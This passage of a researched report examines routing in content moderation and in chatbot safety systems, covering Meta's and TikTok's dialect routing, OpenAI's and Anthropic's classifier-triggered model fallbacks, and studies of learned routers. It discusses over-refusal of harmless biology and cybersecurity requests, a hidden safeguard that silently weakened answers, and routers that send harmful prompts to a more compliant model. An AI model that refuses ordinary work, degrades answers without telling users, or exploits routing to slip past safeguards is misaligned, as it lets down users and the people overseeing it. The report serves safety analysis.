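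Moderators later gave more direct evidence that posts reached the wrong reviewers. For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American research and advocacy group, interviewed 14 people, including six current or former moderators at companies in north-west Africa that review posts for large platforms. Moderators for both Meta and TikTok reported that they received Arabic posts from any country, whatever their own dialect, and that this often led to errors. One moderator blamed most mistakes on a lack of understanding of the language. Six moderators are too few to estimate an error rate, but their accounts support BSR's suspicion.

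TikTok had some regional routing. It divided the Middle East and North Africa into three regions, each with its own slur list and rules, and assigned moderators to one or more of them. Sending a video to the wrong region could therefore change the rules applied to it as well as the reviewer. For example, showing a woman in short sleeves broke the rules for the region that included the Gulf and Sudan, but not those for the other two. Even a correctly routed video might reach a reviewer who didn't know its dialect, because Egypt, Lebanon, Palestine and Syria shared a region. TikTok later merged that region with the one for the Gulf, Sudan and Yemen.

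### Recommendation 9

The ninth of BSR's 21 recommendations was that Meta should "continue establishing mechanisms" to route Arabic posts by dialect or region when they might break its rules.

Meta (2022) promised only to assess whether routing posts by dialect was feasible. It was already testing several options, including hiring reviewers who knew more dialects. After reviewing two years of data, Meta (2023) concluded that dialect routing would make moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise. It expected the work to take time because it required "a fundamental change in our systems".

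Meta (2024) still listed the recommendation as in progress, although it said it had routed Arabic content "more appropriately" after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In November 2024, Meta launched a system that detects a post's dialect and gives priority to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta (2025) marked the recommendation complete in December 2025.

The related tenth recommendation was to assess whether to build a dialect-specific Arabic classifier, because BSR was concerned that the existing classifiers misjudged Palestinian Arabic. In its 2023 update, Meta marked this item complete and announced that it would add a program to recognise Arabic dialects. That program could help a post reach a suitable reviewer, but it wouldn't by itself stop a hostile-speech classifier from wrongly flagging the post.

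In its December 2025 report, Meta says it expects the new routing to make enforcement more accurate. It gives no error rate from before or after the launch. It also doesn't report how often the system identifies the dialect correctly, which would be useful to know because many Arabic sentences are valid in several dialects. Meta labels items "complete" whether they are fully or partially implemented, and it doesn't plan further updates on them.

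ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) contains a joint letter that the free-speech organisation and 11 other groups sent to Meta on 30 October 2024. They acknowledged that Meta had made important improvements, but wrote that its work on dialect routing was incomplete and that its updates lacked "tangible evidence of effective moderation". The first criticism is out of date because dialect routing launched shortly after they sent the letter. The second still applies to dialect routing, because the final report doesn't include the accuracy figures they requested.

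Even an accurate dialect detector can't make up for a shortage of reviewers. Suppose reviewers who know Palestinian Arabic can handle 1,200 posts a day, and a detector recognises 80% of the posts in that dialect. If 1,000 posts need review on an ordinary day, the detector will send them 800. If 10,000 need review, it will send them 8,000, but they can still review only 1,200, or 12% of the total. A perfect detector wouldn't raise that share. Meta designed its system to respond to shifts in demand, but it hasn't explained who reviews the remaining posts during a surge.

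Comparing error rates in 2021 and 2025 wouldn't isolate the effect of routing, because Meta also changed its rules in between. In January 2024, it replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", which could have reduced wrong removals even if every post had gone to the same reviewer as before. A fairer comparison would apply the same rules to posts from shortly before and after November 2024 and have speakers of each dialect check the decisions.

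### Hebrew comments and a lower threshold

Meta launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech in 2022 and marked that recommendation complete the next year. But Shtaya (2023), in *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism*, writes that soon after 7 October 2023 Meta admitted internally that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. An Instagram comment could therefore be correctly labeled as Hebrew and still not reach the classifier.

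There is little public evidence about the classifier's accuracy. According to internal documents in a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta had no "policy precision" measure for its enforcement in Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several ways to measure accuracy, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers. Nashif, the director of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta was "doing something" but that it was "not very effective". 7amleh collects complaints about moderation, which can reveal errors but not how common they are.

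Meta also changed the threshold for removing hostile comments on Instagram. Its systems normally removed a comment only if they rated it at least 80% likely to be hostile. According to Shtaya, Meta lowered this to 40% in Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the occupied Palestinian territory, and then to 25% in the Palestinian territory alone. A Meta manager said hostile comments kept appearing after the first change, especially from the Palestinian territories (Wall Street Journal, 2023).

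If the classifier's scores matched the real probabilities, one in five comments with a score of 80% would be harmless, compared with three in four at 25%. The scores may have been less reliable than that for Palestinian Arabic, which Meta's tools had difficulty parsing, according to the newspaper. But Meta's rules prescribed the 25% threshold for comments from Ramallah, so the additional false alarms there resulted from policy rather than a routing error.

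### A TikTok reviewer in Kenya

Posts in many African languages can go to reviewers who don't understand the language at all. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, retells the account of Bereket Tsegay, a former TikTok moderator in Kenya, from a March 2026 article in the Christian Science Monitor. Tsegay spoke Amharic, but his queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages.

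The reviewer usually left a video up if nothing in it looked wrong and nobody had reported it. If many people had reported it, he took it down. As a result, a spoken threat in Dinka could stay up if the pictures looked harmless and nobody complained, and a harmless video could come down if enough people disliked it.

This is one person's secondhand account, and both men have a stake in the subject. Platform.coop reports that Tsegay led union organising at Teleperformance Kenya, where he moderated for TikTok. Chamisa founded a company that builds moderation tools for African-language videos. Still, the account resembles what Arabic moderators told the Center for Democracy and Technology.

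It doesn't explain why the videos reached him. If a detector had mistaken Dinka for Amharic, a better detector would help. If TikTok had no reviewer who spoke Dinka, it would need to hire one or find another way to check the videos. TikTok told the Christian Science Monitor that it uses technology and human moderators across many languages and is expanding its coverage. It declined to say which African languages its AI tools cover.

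Knowing a post's language may not be enough to choose the right reviewer either. KICTANet's *Content Moderation of Kiswahili on Social Media Platforms* found that TikTok tried to consider local context when moderating Swahili, but was limited by having mostly Kenyan moderators. The discussion platform JamiiForums instead employed native moderators from each country. A router that uses only the label "Swahili" can't match posts to moderators by country.

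### Meta's move to AI review in 2026

Meta now plans to give much of this work to AI. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside moderation companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models. Later that year, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) confirmed that deployment had begun.

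Meta's shift from human reviewers to AI may happen quickly. In June, Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that AI already did half of Meta's content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Meta wanted to move more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats to AI by the end of the year.

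Hutchinson's headline is about staff and the other report is about workload, and staff and workload can differ a lot. Suppose 900 easy cases take a minute each and 100 hard ones take five minutes each. If AI takes over all the easy cases, it handles 90% of all cases but saves only 64% of the reviewers' time.

MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) describes Meta's plan as rerouting requests for human review to language models. If the same model reviews posts in every language, a wrong language label can no longer send a post to the wrong reviewer. But the model, like a human reviewer, may still misread the dialect.

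Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang and code words. The 98% is a share of people, so someone who speaks both Swahili and Luo could count as covered even if the system handles only Swahili. The figure also doesn't measure accuracy.

In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta doesn't break these results down by language, so an overall improvement could hide worse performance in some languages, as with the larger Qwen3Guard model in Arabic.

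The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital rights groups, points out in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May 2026 included people on its integrity teams. It argues that weaker moderation will do the most harm in poorer countries and to people who already face political or social exclusion.

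Meta's March announcement doesn't mention the dialect routing it launched in 2024, so it's unclear whether that system will continue and which posts it will handle. People will still play a key part in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Those cases will need reviewers who understand the dialect, but many of Meta's reviewers have worked for the outside companies it now plans to use less.

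## What happens when a classifier decides which chatbot model answers?

Chatbot services also route messages, usually to another model instead of a human reviewer. A routing error can give a harmless user a weaker answer, or leave a dangerous request with a model capable enough to help with it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both built such systems and changed them after users complained.

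### OpenAI's GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered several models. A fast model answered most questions, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers) handled the harder ones, and a router chose between them. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

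OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. These signals can help identify questions that need more thought, but they are less useful for safety. A user who gets help with something harmful has no reason to switch models and may well prefer that answer. The choice of model could affect safety because OpenAI, as a precaution, treated the reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and gave it extra safeguards.

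GPT-5's router broke soon after launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the "autoswitcher" was out of service for much of a day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*). ChatGPT kept answering, so users saw no error message to explain the change, and many blamed the new model for simple mistakes in maths and geography. Altman also promised to change the decision boundary, which determines whether a question goes to the fast model or the reasoning model. This suggests the router sometimes chose badly even when it was working.

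OpenAI planned to merge its fast and reasoning models into one, which would make this router unnecessary. In December 2025, it stopped automatically switching users on its free and Go plans to the reasoning model and gave them the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

### Messages about distress

In September 2025, OpenAI began using the router for safety as well. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) reported that some ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions and that the company faced a lawsuit over a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI planned to have reasoning models answer messages that showed acute distress. It expected these models' slower answers to be safer and more consistent, according to The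 Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router made a new decision for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported that it gave no notice otherwise. If a user who had chosen the older GPT-4o wrote five messages about a breakup and only the third triggered a switch, another model would answer that message, perhaps in a noticeably different tone, and GPT-4o would answer the rest.

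Many paying users were angry that OpenAI had overridden their choice of model. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they couldn't turn the routing off and that one complained of "silent overrides". The rule was also vague. OpenAI had announced the routing for acute distress, but Turley's statement covered "sensitive and emotional topics", and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be. Someone whose message about a breakup was rerouted therefore couldn't tell whether the router had made a mistake or correctly applied a very broad rule.

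On 3 October, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it had trained its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond to distress as well as the reasoning model did. The router would now send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a model without reasoning. Sending these messages to the reasoning model, which had been correct in September, was now a routing error.

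OpenAI also planned to predict whether each user was under 18 and give minors a more protected version of ChatGPT. When the prediction was uncertain, the service would treat the user as a minor, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). This fallback resembles failing closed. Adults could correct a wrong guess by verifying their age.

It's less clear how OpenAI handles messages about distress now. In February 2026, it retired GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT, so the October rule can't still apply in its original form. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a different method, in which the company trained ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up over time and, in rare, high-risk cases, gave it short "safety summaries" of relevant earlier conversations.

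In difficult tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses by the default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. If the first figure is a relative increase, safe responses might have risen from 50% to about 70%, leaving about 30% unsafe, or from 70% to about 97%, leaving about 3% unsafe.

The announcement doesn't mention switching models. By October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* listed GPT-6 Sol as the chat model for most paid plans and GPT-6 Luna for the free and Go plans. A distressed user's plan therefore affects which model answers, but it's unclear whether a router still moves sensitive messages between models.

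### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to the public, so Anthropic added classifiers to limit its most dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In Anthropic's apps, when a classifier fired, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers using the API (the interface programs use to call the model) got a refusal with a reason unless they had set up a fallback.

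Anthropic made the classifiers broad on purpose. Useful and dangerous biology can look alike. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first.

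If a student had asked Fable 5 how vaccines work and Opus had answered, the switch would have been a false alarm, because the question was harmless. It probably would not have been a routing error, because Anthropic's rules at launch sent most biology questions to Opus, and a perfectly accurate biology detector would have sent this one there too.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts dangerous and harmless requests together, so it doesn't show how many were false alarms. The rate also varies widely between users. Someone planning a holiday might never trigger them, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

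### The safeguard without a notice

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, for requests about building the most advanced language models, such as the design of specialised AI chips. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Fable's answers less effective rather than switch models, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Possible methods included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and retraining a small set of its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

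A false alarm here could do more damage than one that triggers a visible fallback. Suppose an engineer asks Fable to review a plan for training a small model, and the safeguard wrongly fires. The engineer might take the deliberately weakened review as evidence that the plan is sound, or that Fable is bad at this kind of work. Either way, the engineer would have no reason to ask another model or report the mistake.

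Anthropic reversed the policy on 11 June, two days after launch. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards can be probed and so take longer to make robust, while invisible ones can be narrower, with "very few false positives". Outsiders could not easily check the claim about false positives, because the people affected could not tell that they were. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

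OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. In February 2026, a user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained that false cybersecurity alarms were locking people out of the new model. OpenAI had not yet added a planned notice to tell users about the rerouting. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April, Codex notified users when it sent a flagged request to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in cybersecurity. Repeated flags could send all of a user's requests there. Vaughan counted dozens of reported false alarms, enough to confirm that they happened but not to estimate how often.

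| System | What happened to a flagged message | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Another model answered | Only if the user asked |
| Codex, April 2026 | GPT-5.2 answered | Yes |
| Fable 5 at launch: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 answered in the apps | Yes |
| Fable 5 at launch: building advanced language models | Fable 5 gave a weakened answer | No |
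| The same safeguard after the reversal | Opus 4.8 answered in the apps | Yes |

### Narrowing the biology classifier

Three days after launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export-control directive. It later restored access to Fable 5 and replaced the biology classifier in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

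The classifier learns from a written set of rules about which content to allow. Anthropic rewrote those rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic also narrowed the safety margin, the band of requests that are very likely harmless but still trigger a fallback. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology should now reach Fable far more often. Dual-use requests, which could serve good or harmful purposes, still go to a weaker model in areas like virology, toxicology and molecular design.

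The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, so it can't show whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests. Suppose a service receives 100,000 biology requests, ten of them dangerous. The old classifier flags 80,000, including all ten, and the new one flags 12,000. The reduction is 85% whether those 12,000 include all ten dangerous requests or only nine. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

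### The current rules

By autumn 2026, Anthropic had also added fallbacks to some of its Opus models. The table below combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Flagged topic | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
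| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Building advanced language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Distillation | An Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

Neither help page covers the newer model that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including uploaded files, search results and saved memories. A student who asks Claude to tidy a reading list could trigger a fallback because one of the listed papers is about virology. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If a false alarm occurs at the third of twenty messages and the user does nothing, Opus answers the last eighteen. In 2025, ChatGPT routed each message separately, so the same false alarm would have changed only one answer.

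If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do next. Developers who haven't set up a fallback get the success code 200 with a stop reason, so a program that checks only the status code could miss the block, as with Microsoft's filter.

Anthropic has also adjusted the cybersecurity rules. Fable 5.1 allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code, according to its system card. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe on Opus 5 that screens every request by reading the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second check.

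OpenAI's newer safeguards more often delay or stop a request than silently replace the model. For some requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI shows a message about extra checks and lets the user retry with a faster, less capable model. With GPT-6 Astra, the ChatGPT and Codex apps may ask the user to review a flagged action, while a task run through the API stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI warned that these measures could interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. For users flagged as potentially high risk, OpenAI can also keep Astra but apply a stricter policy that makes it refuse more requests, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

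### What each error costs, and what the companies have measured

A false alarm gives the user the weaker model's answer, and the loss depends on how much worse that model is at the task. It can also cost the user money, because Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before Claude starts to answer, and charges separately for the Opus answer. A miss leaves the stronger model available for a dangerous request, and the harm depends on how much more that model can help than the weaker one. Anthropic argues for broad classifiers because a single miss in biology could be catastrophic, which would justify many false alarms.

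Neither company gives an actual false-alarm rate in these announcements and help pages, and the evidence on misses comes from tests:

| System | Published on false alarms | Published on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions; biology fallbacks later cut by about 85% | No compliance with harmful cybersecurity requests in one outside test |
| OpenAI's API cybersecurity checks | A "small portion of traffic" affected | No rate |
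| ChatGPT's handling of distress | No rate | Percentage improvements in safe responses |

The API entry comes from OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. Anthropic says that, as of September 2026, its false-alarm rates were lowest for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, but it doesn't publish the rates. The outside test of Fable 5 used single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Its result of zero is encouraging but doesn't establish the miss rate on real traffic, where people word requests differently and spread them over long conversations.

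### A test score that depends on the route

Fallbacks also make it difficult to measure a model. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, many of them in areas that Fable 5's classifiers covered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Vals AI's results, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had blocked. When Vals AI counted each block as a failure, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

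If both scores come from the same run, Opus correctly answered 37.62% of all questions (93.18 − 55.56), which is about two fifths of the correct answers in the higher score. The classifiers must have blocked at least that 37.62%, and at most 44.44%, because Fable correctly answered 55.56% itself. Opus was therefore right on at least about 85% of the questions it received.

The higher score is close to what an app user would have experienced, and the lower score is close to what a developer without a fallback would have received. When a classifier wrongly flagged one of these questions, the app user lost little because Opus could answer most of them, but the developer got no answer. Neither score measures what Fable could do without its classifiers.

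An average over many subjects can hide this. On the overall Vals Index, counting blocks as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Evaluators could also miss the switches, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each one in a separate log event rather than in the answer. A program that collected only answers would have credited them all to Fable. A new classifier can also make a score out of date even if the model stays the same. This probably happened to the June biology results when Anthropic replaced the classifier in August.

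### Evidence by language

None of these announcements breaks down fallbacks or errors by language. Anthropic's system card includes tests of the model in many languages and notes that the quality of its output varies, but those tests don't measure routing. A rate that averages under 5% could still be much higher in a less common language.

Translation affected small guard models more than the strongest models in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, so a classifier's size may matter. Anthropic describes its biology classifiers as smaller AI systems, which is a reason to test them in several languages, though not evidence that they fail.

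Distress may be especially hard to recognise across dialects. A classifier that doesn't know African-American English might react to "bored" and "die" in the tweet about a dying phone and send it to another model. It might also miss a Swiss German message from someone in danger. A notice about the switch can alert the first user to the mistake, but the second user would see nothing unusual because no switch takes place.

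## Do learned routers send harmful requests to the safer model?

OpenAI and Anthropic built classifiers that send a message to a different model based on its subject. Developers build many other routers mainly to save money, sending hard questions to a large model and the rest to a cheaper one. They train these routers on examples of which model answered well. A router trained this way can send a harmful request to the model more willing to help with it.

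### Quality minus cost

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, describe the goal as finding the routing rule *R* with the highest value of

λQ(R) − C(R)

where Q is the quality of the answers, C is their cost, and λ sets how much quality is worth. Suppose the strong model would answer the student's exam question with a quality of 0.90 at a cost of 0.20, and the weak model would manage 0.80 at a cost of 0.02. If λ is 1, the strong model scores 0.70 and the weak one 0.78, so the weak model answers. If λ is 3, the scores are 2.50 and 2.38, and the strong model answers.

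The result depends on how quality is defined. RouteLLM, the open-source method that Kassem and colleagues tested, trains a router on 80,000 comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two models' answers, and on 120,000 synthetic examples. The router learns to predict how likely the strong model's answer is to win, and it uses the strong model only if that probability is above a threshold.

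This goal doesn't measure harm separately. Suppose the strong model refuses to write the threatening note to the neighbour, and the weak model writes it. A person who wanted the note might rate it 0.80 and the refusal 0.30. The router then chooses the weak model at every value of λ, and the weak model's lead grows if the builder is willing to pay more for quality. This route is correct under the router's rules, which cover only quality and cost.

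### Fifty harmful prompts

Kassem and colleagues gave three open routers 50 harmful prompts from the safety benchmark AdvBench and counted how many each router sent to GPT-4o, the stronger model, instead of Mistral-7B. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon's Bedrock service, one that chooses between two Meta models and one that chooses between two Anthropic models. The table shows the share of prompts each router sent to the stronger model of its pair.

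| Router | Harmful prompts | Simple maths | Writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open) | 4% | 100% | 20% |
| BERT (open) | 8% | 98% | 45% |
| Llama-3 8B classifier (open) | 48% | 100% | 55% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3% | 70% | 75% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% | 64% | 70% |

Mistral-7B complied with every harmful prompt written in plain language, and GPT-4o complied with none. A service using the first open router to choose between them would therefore have complied with 96% of these prompts. With the other two routers, it would have complied with 92% and 52%. A coin toss between the models would have resulted in about 50% compliance, and using GPT-4o alone would have resulted in none.

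Fifty prompts is a small sample. The third router's 24 out of 50 is consistent with a true share of about 34% to 63%, so it may be no worse than a coin toss. The other two routers, at two and four out of 50, are clearly below half. GPT-4o complied with none of the prompts, but its true compliance rate could be as high as about 7%.

The routers seem to have reacted to the type of task more than its difficulty. Kassem and colleagues chose maths questions that the weaker model could answer as well as GPT-4o, yet the open routers sent nearly all of them to GPT-4o. The matrix-factorisation router sent GPT-4o only a fifth of the writing tasks. A request for a threatening note looks like a writing task, so this router would probably have sent it to Mistral-7B.

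The training data may explain some of this. Of the 48 harmful prompts that went to the weaker model, 45 closely resembled training examples. But Kassem and colleagues describe the relevant training examples as mostly favouring the strong model, which would lead the router to send these prompts there instead. The cause therefore remains unclear.

As with safety filters, the choice between two models matters only if they respond differently, so the 10% figure for Bedrock's Anthropic router isn't evidence of harm by itself. Kassem and colleagues report no compliance rates for that pair of models, and the cheaper Claude model may also have refused most of the prompts.

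GPT-4o and Mistral-7B are now old, and their compliance rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The training goal, however, is still in use. According to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), which includes a survey of current routers, they differ mainly in how they predict quality and cost, and all of them treat each message in isolation.

### Scoring usefulness and safety separately

More recent models still have different strengths. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 open models by utility (correct and useful answers to ordinary questions) and security (good behaviour on nine kinds of safety test). Foundation-Sec-8B came first in security but ninth in utility, while Qwen3.5-27B came fourth in utility but ninth in security. A router that selects for utility can therefore pick one of the less safe models.

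Zhang and colleagues built a router that predicts the two qualities separately. A small classifier first estimates *w*, the probability that the message is security-sensitive, and the router combines the predictions as

Q = (1 − w) × utility + w × security

before it subtracts a penalty for cost. Suppose model A has a utility of 0.90 and a security of 0.40, while model B has 0.60 and 0.95, and they cost the same. If *w* is 0.1, A scores 0.85 and B 0.635. If *w* is 0.9, A scores 0.45 and B 0.915. The two are level at a *w* of about 0.35. A threat that the classifier rates at 0.2 would still go to A, so this design again relies on an input classifier that can misjudge a message.

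Zhang and colleagues scored each router on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is always making the best choice. On security tests from familiar sources, R2-Router, the best of the older routers overall, scored 39.1. On tests from new sources it scored 0.3, and two other older routers fell to −9.1 and −14.3. The medium-sized version of the new router fell from 70.9 on familiar sources to 49.8 on new ones. The team designed both the new router and the benchmark, which may favour their approach, but these three older routers still scored close to or below random choice on new sources.

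*RADE* (2026) recommends a related change, in which a router accounts for the severity of a possible failure as well as the likely quality of the answer. It also recommends that a service be able to escalate after the model has answered, because a cheap route can look adequate at first and fail later.

### Choosing between a small and a large filter

A router can also choose the safety filter. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The small filter uses less compute but makes more mistakes. For example, it flagged an answer about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman*, which the large filter correctly judged safe.

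Lee and colleagues ran both filters on texts with known labels and marked a text "hard" if the small filter got it wrong and the large one got it right. They then trained a small neural network to recognise hard texts from the small filter's internal activity. In use, the small filter checks every message, and the large one checks only those the network classifies as hard.

On one test set of 1,689 texts, the potential gain was large:

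| Filter used | F1 | Texts sent to the large filter |
|---|---|---|
| Small only | 0.67 | 0% |
| Large only | 0.71 | 100% |
| Perfect choice for each text | 0.81 | 5.09% |

A router that always picks the better filter for each request is safer than using the large filter every time, because the large filter makes some mistakes that the small one doesn't.

The trained router made many mistakes in picking out the hard texts. Its F1 averaged 0.50 over six test sets, and 0.53 when the large filter was IBM's Granite Guardian. On the test set above, it was 0.54. About 86 of those 1,689 texts are hard. If the router sent 86 texts to the large filter, an F1 of 0.54 would mean that about 47 of them were hard. The router would miss the other 39 hard texts and send 39 that didn't need the large filter.

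That makes 78 wrong choices, or 4.6% of all texts. A router that never used the large filter would make 86, or 5.1%, so the routers would have almost the same overall accuracy. But the two kinds of mistake have different effects. When the router misses a hard text, the small filter's wrong verdict always stands. Sending an easy text to the large filter usually only takes more time, but it can also replace a right verdict with a wrong one.

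Lee and colleagues proved a limit on the total cost. If P is the share of wrong choices, then

extra loss ≤ M × √P

where the loss penalises confident wrong verdicts, the extra loss is relative to perfect choice, and M measures how much the two filters' losses typically differ. If M is 0.5 and 4% of choices are wrong, the extra loss is at most 0.10. Cutting wrong choices to 1% lowers the limit only to 0.05. The real cost may be much smaller, because a wrong choice between two filters that agree costs nothing.

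Even with these errors, the router with the two Llama Guards scored about as well as the large filter alone and took less time. It also beat a simpler rule that uses the large filter whenever the small one's prediction is uncertain. That rule averaged an F1 of 0.35 for finding hard texts. Uncertainty in the small filter's prediction doesn't indicate whether the large filter would do any better.

Lee and colleagues warn that the router may choose badly if its training examples don't cover enough kinds of text. They don't report results by language. If the small filter can't interpret a threat in Swiss German, its internal activity may not mark the message as hard, and the router would not send it to the large filter.

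### Choosing instructions by risk

PrimeGuard keeps the same model and changes its instructions. Manczak, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *PrimeGuard*, run one copy of a language model as a guard, which reads the service's rules and the user's message. The guard assigns one of three risk levels and writes a short tip for the answer:

- **No violation:** a second copy answers, with a tip that encourages it to be helpful.
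- **Direct violation:** the second copy receives an instruction to refuse politely.
- **Potential violation:** the guard reconsiders the message and writes the answer itself.

The team tested this on about 1,740 unsafe prompts and on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. They compared it with the models' ordinary safety training alone and with "intention analysis", which has no separate routes and asks a model to work out what the user wants before answering. An AI judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 5 on a third set of prompts, which contained ordinary requests.

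| Model | Method | Safe responses to unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | Ordinary training | 60.8% | 0.8% | 4.17 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Intention analysis | 97.1% | 0.0% | 4.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | PrimeGuard | 97.0% | 0.0% | 4.29 |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary training | 48.9% | 0.0% | 3.99 |
| Mistral 7B | Intention analysis | 97.8% | 6.4% | 3.57 |
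| Mistral 7B | PrimeGuard | 97.2% | 10.4% | 4.01 |
| Phi-3-mini | Ordinary training | 76.2% | 12.0% | 3.88 |
| Phi-3-mini | Intention analysis | 97.9% | 48.0% | 3.19 |
| Phi-3-mini | PrimeGuard | 97.9% | 20.0% | 3.74 |

PrimeGuard made all three models much safer, but so did intention analysis, which uses no routing. The main benefit of routing was more helpful answers. Small differences in the safety results mean little, because the AI judge agreed with human readers on only 87.6% of a sample of 100 responses.

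Manczak and colleagues don't report how often the guard assigned the wrong risk level, but one of their experiments gives an indirect estimate of the effect of those errors. When they sent every message to Mistral 7B down the "potential violation" route instead of using the router, unsafe responses fell from 48 to 32 and refusals of harmless prompts fell from 13 to 5, but helpfulness on ordinary requests dropped from 4.0 to 3.5.

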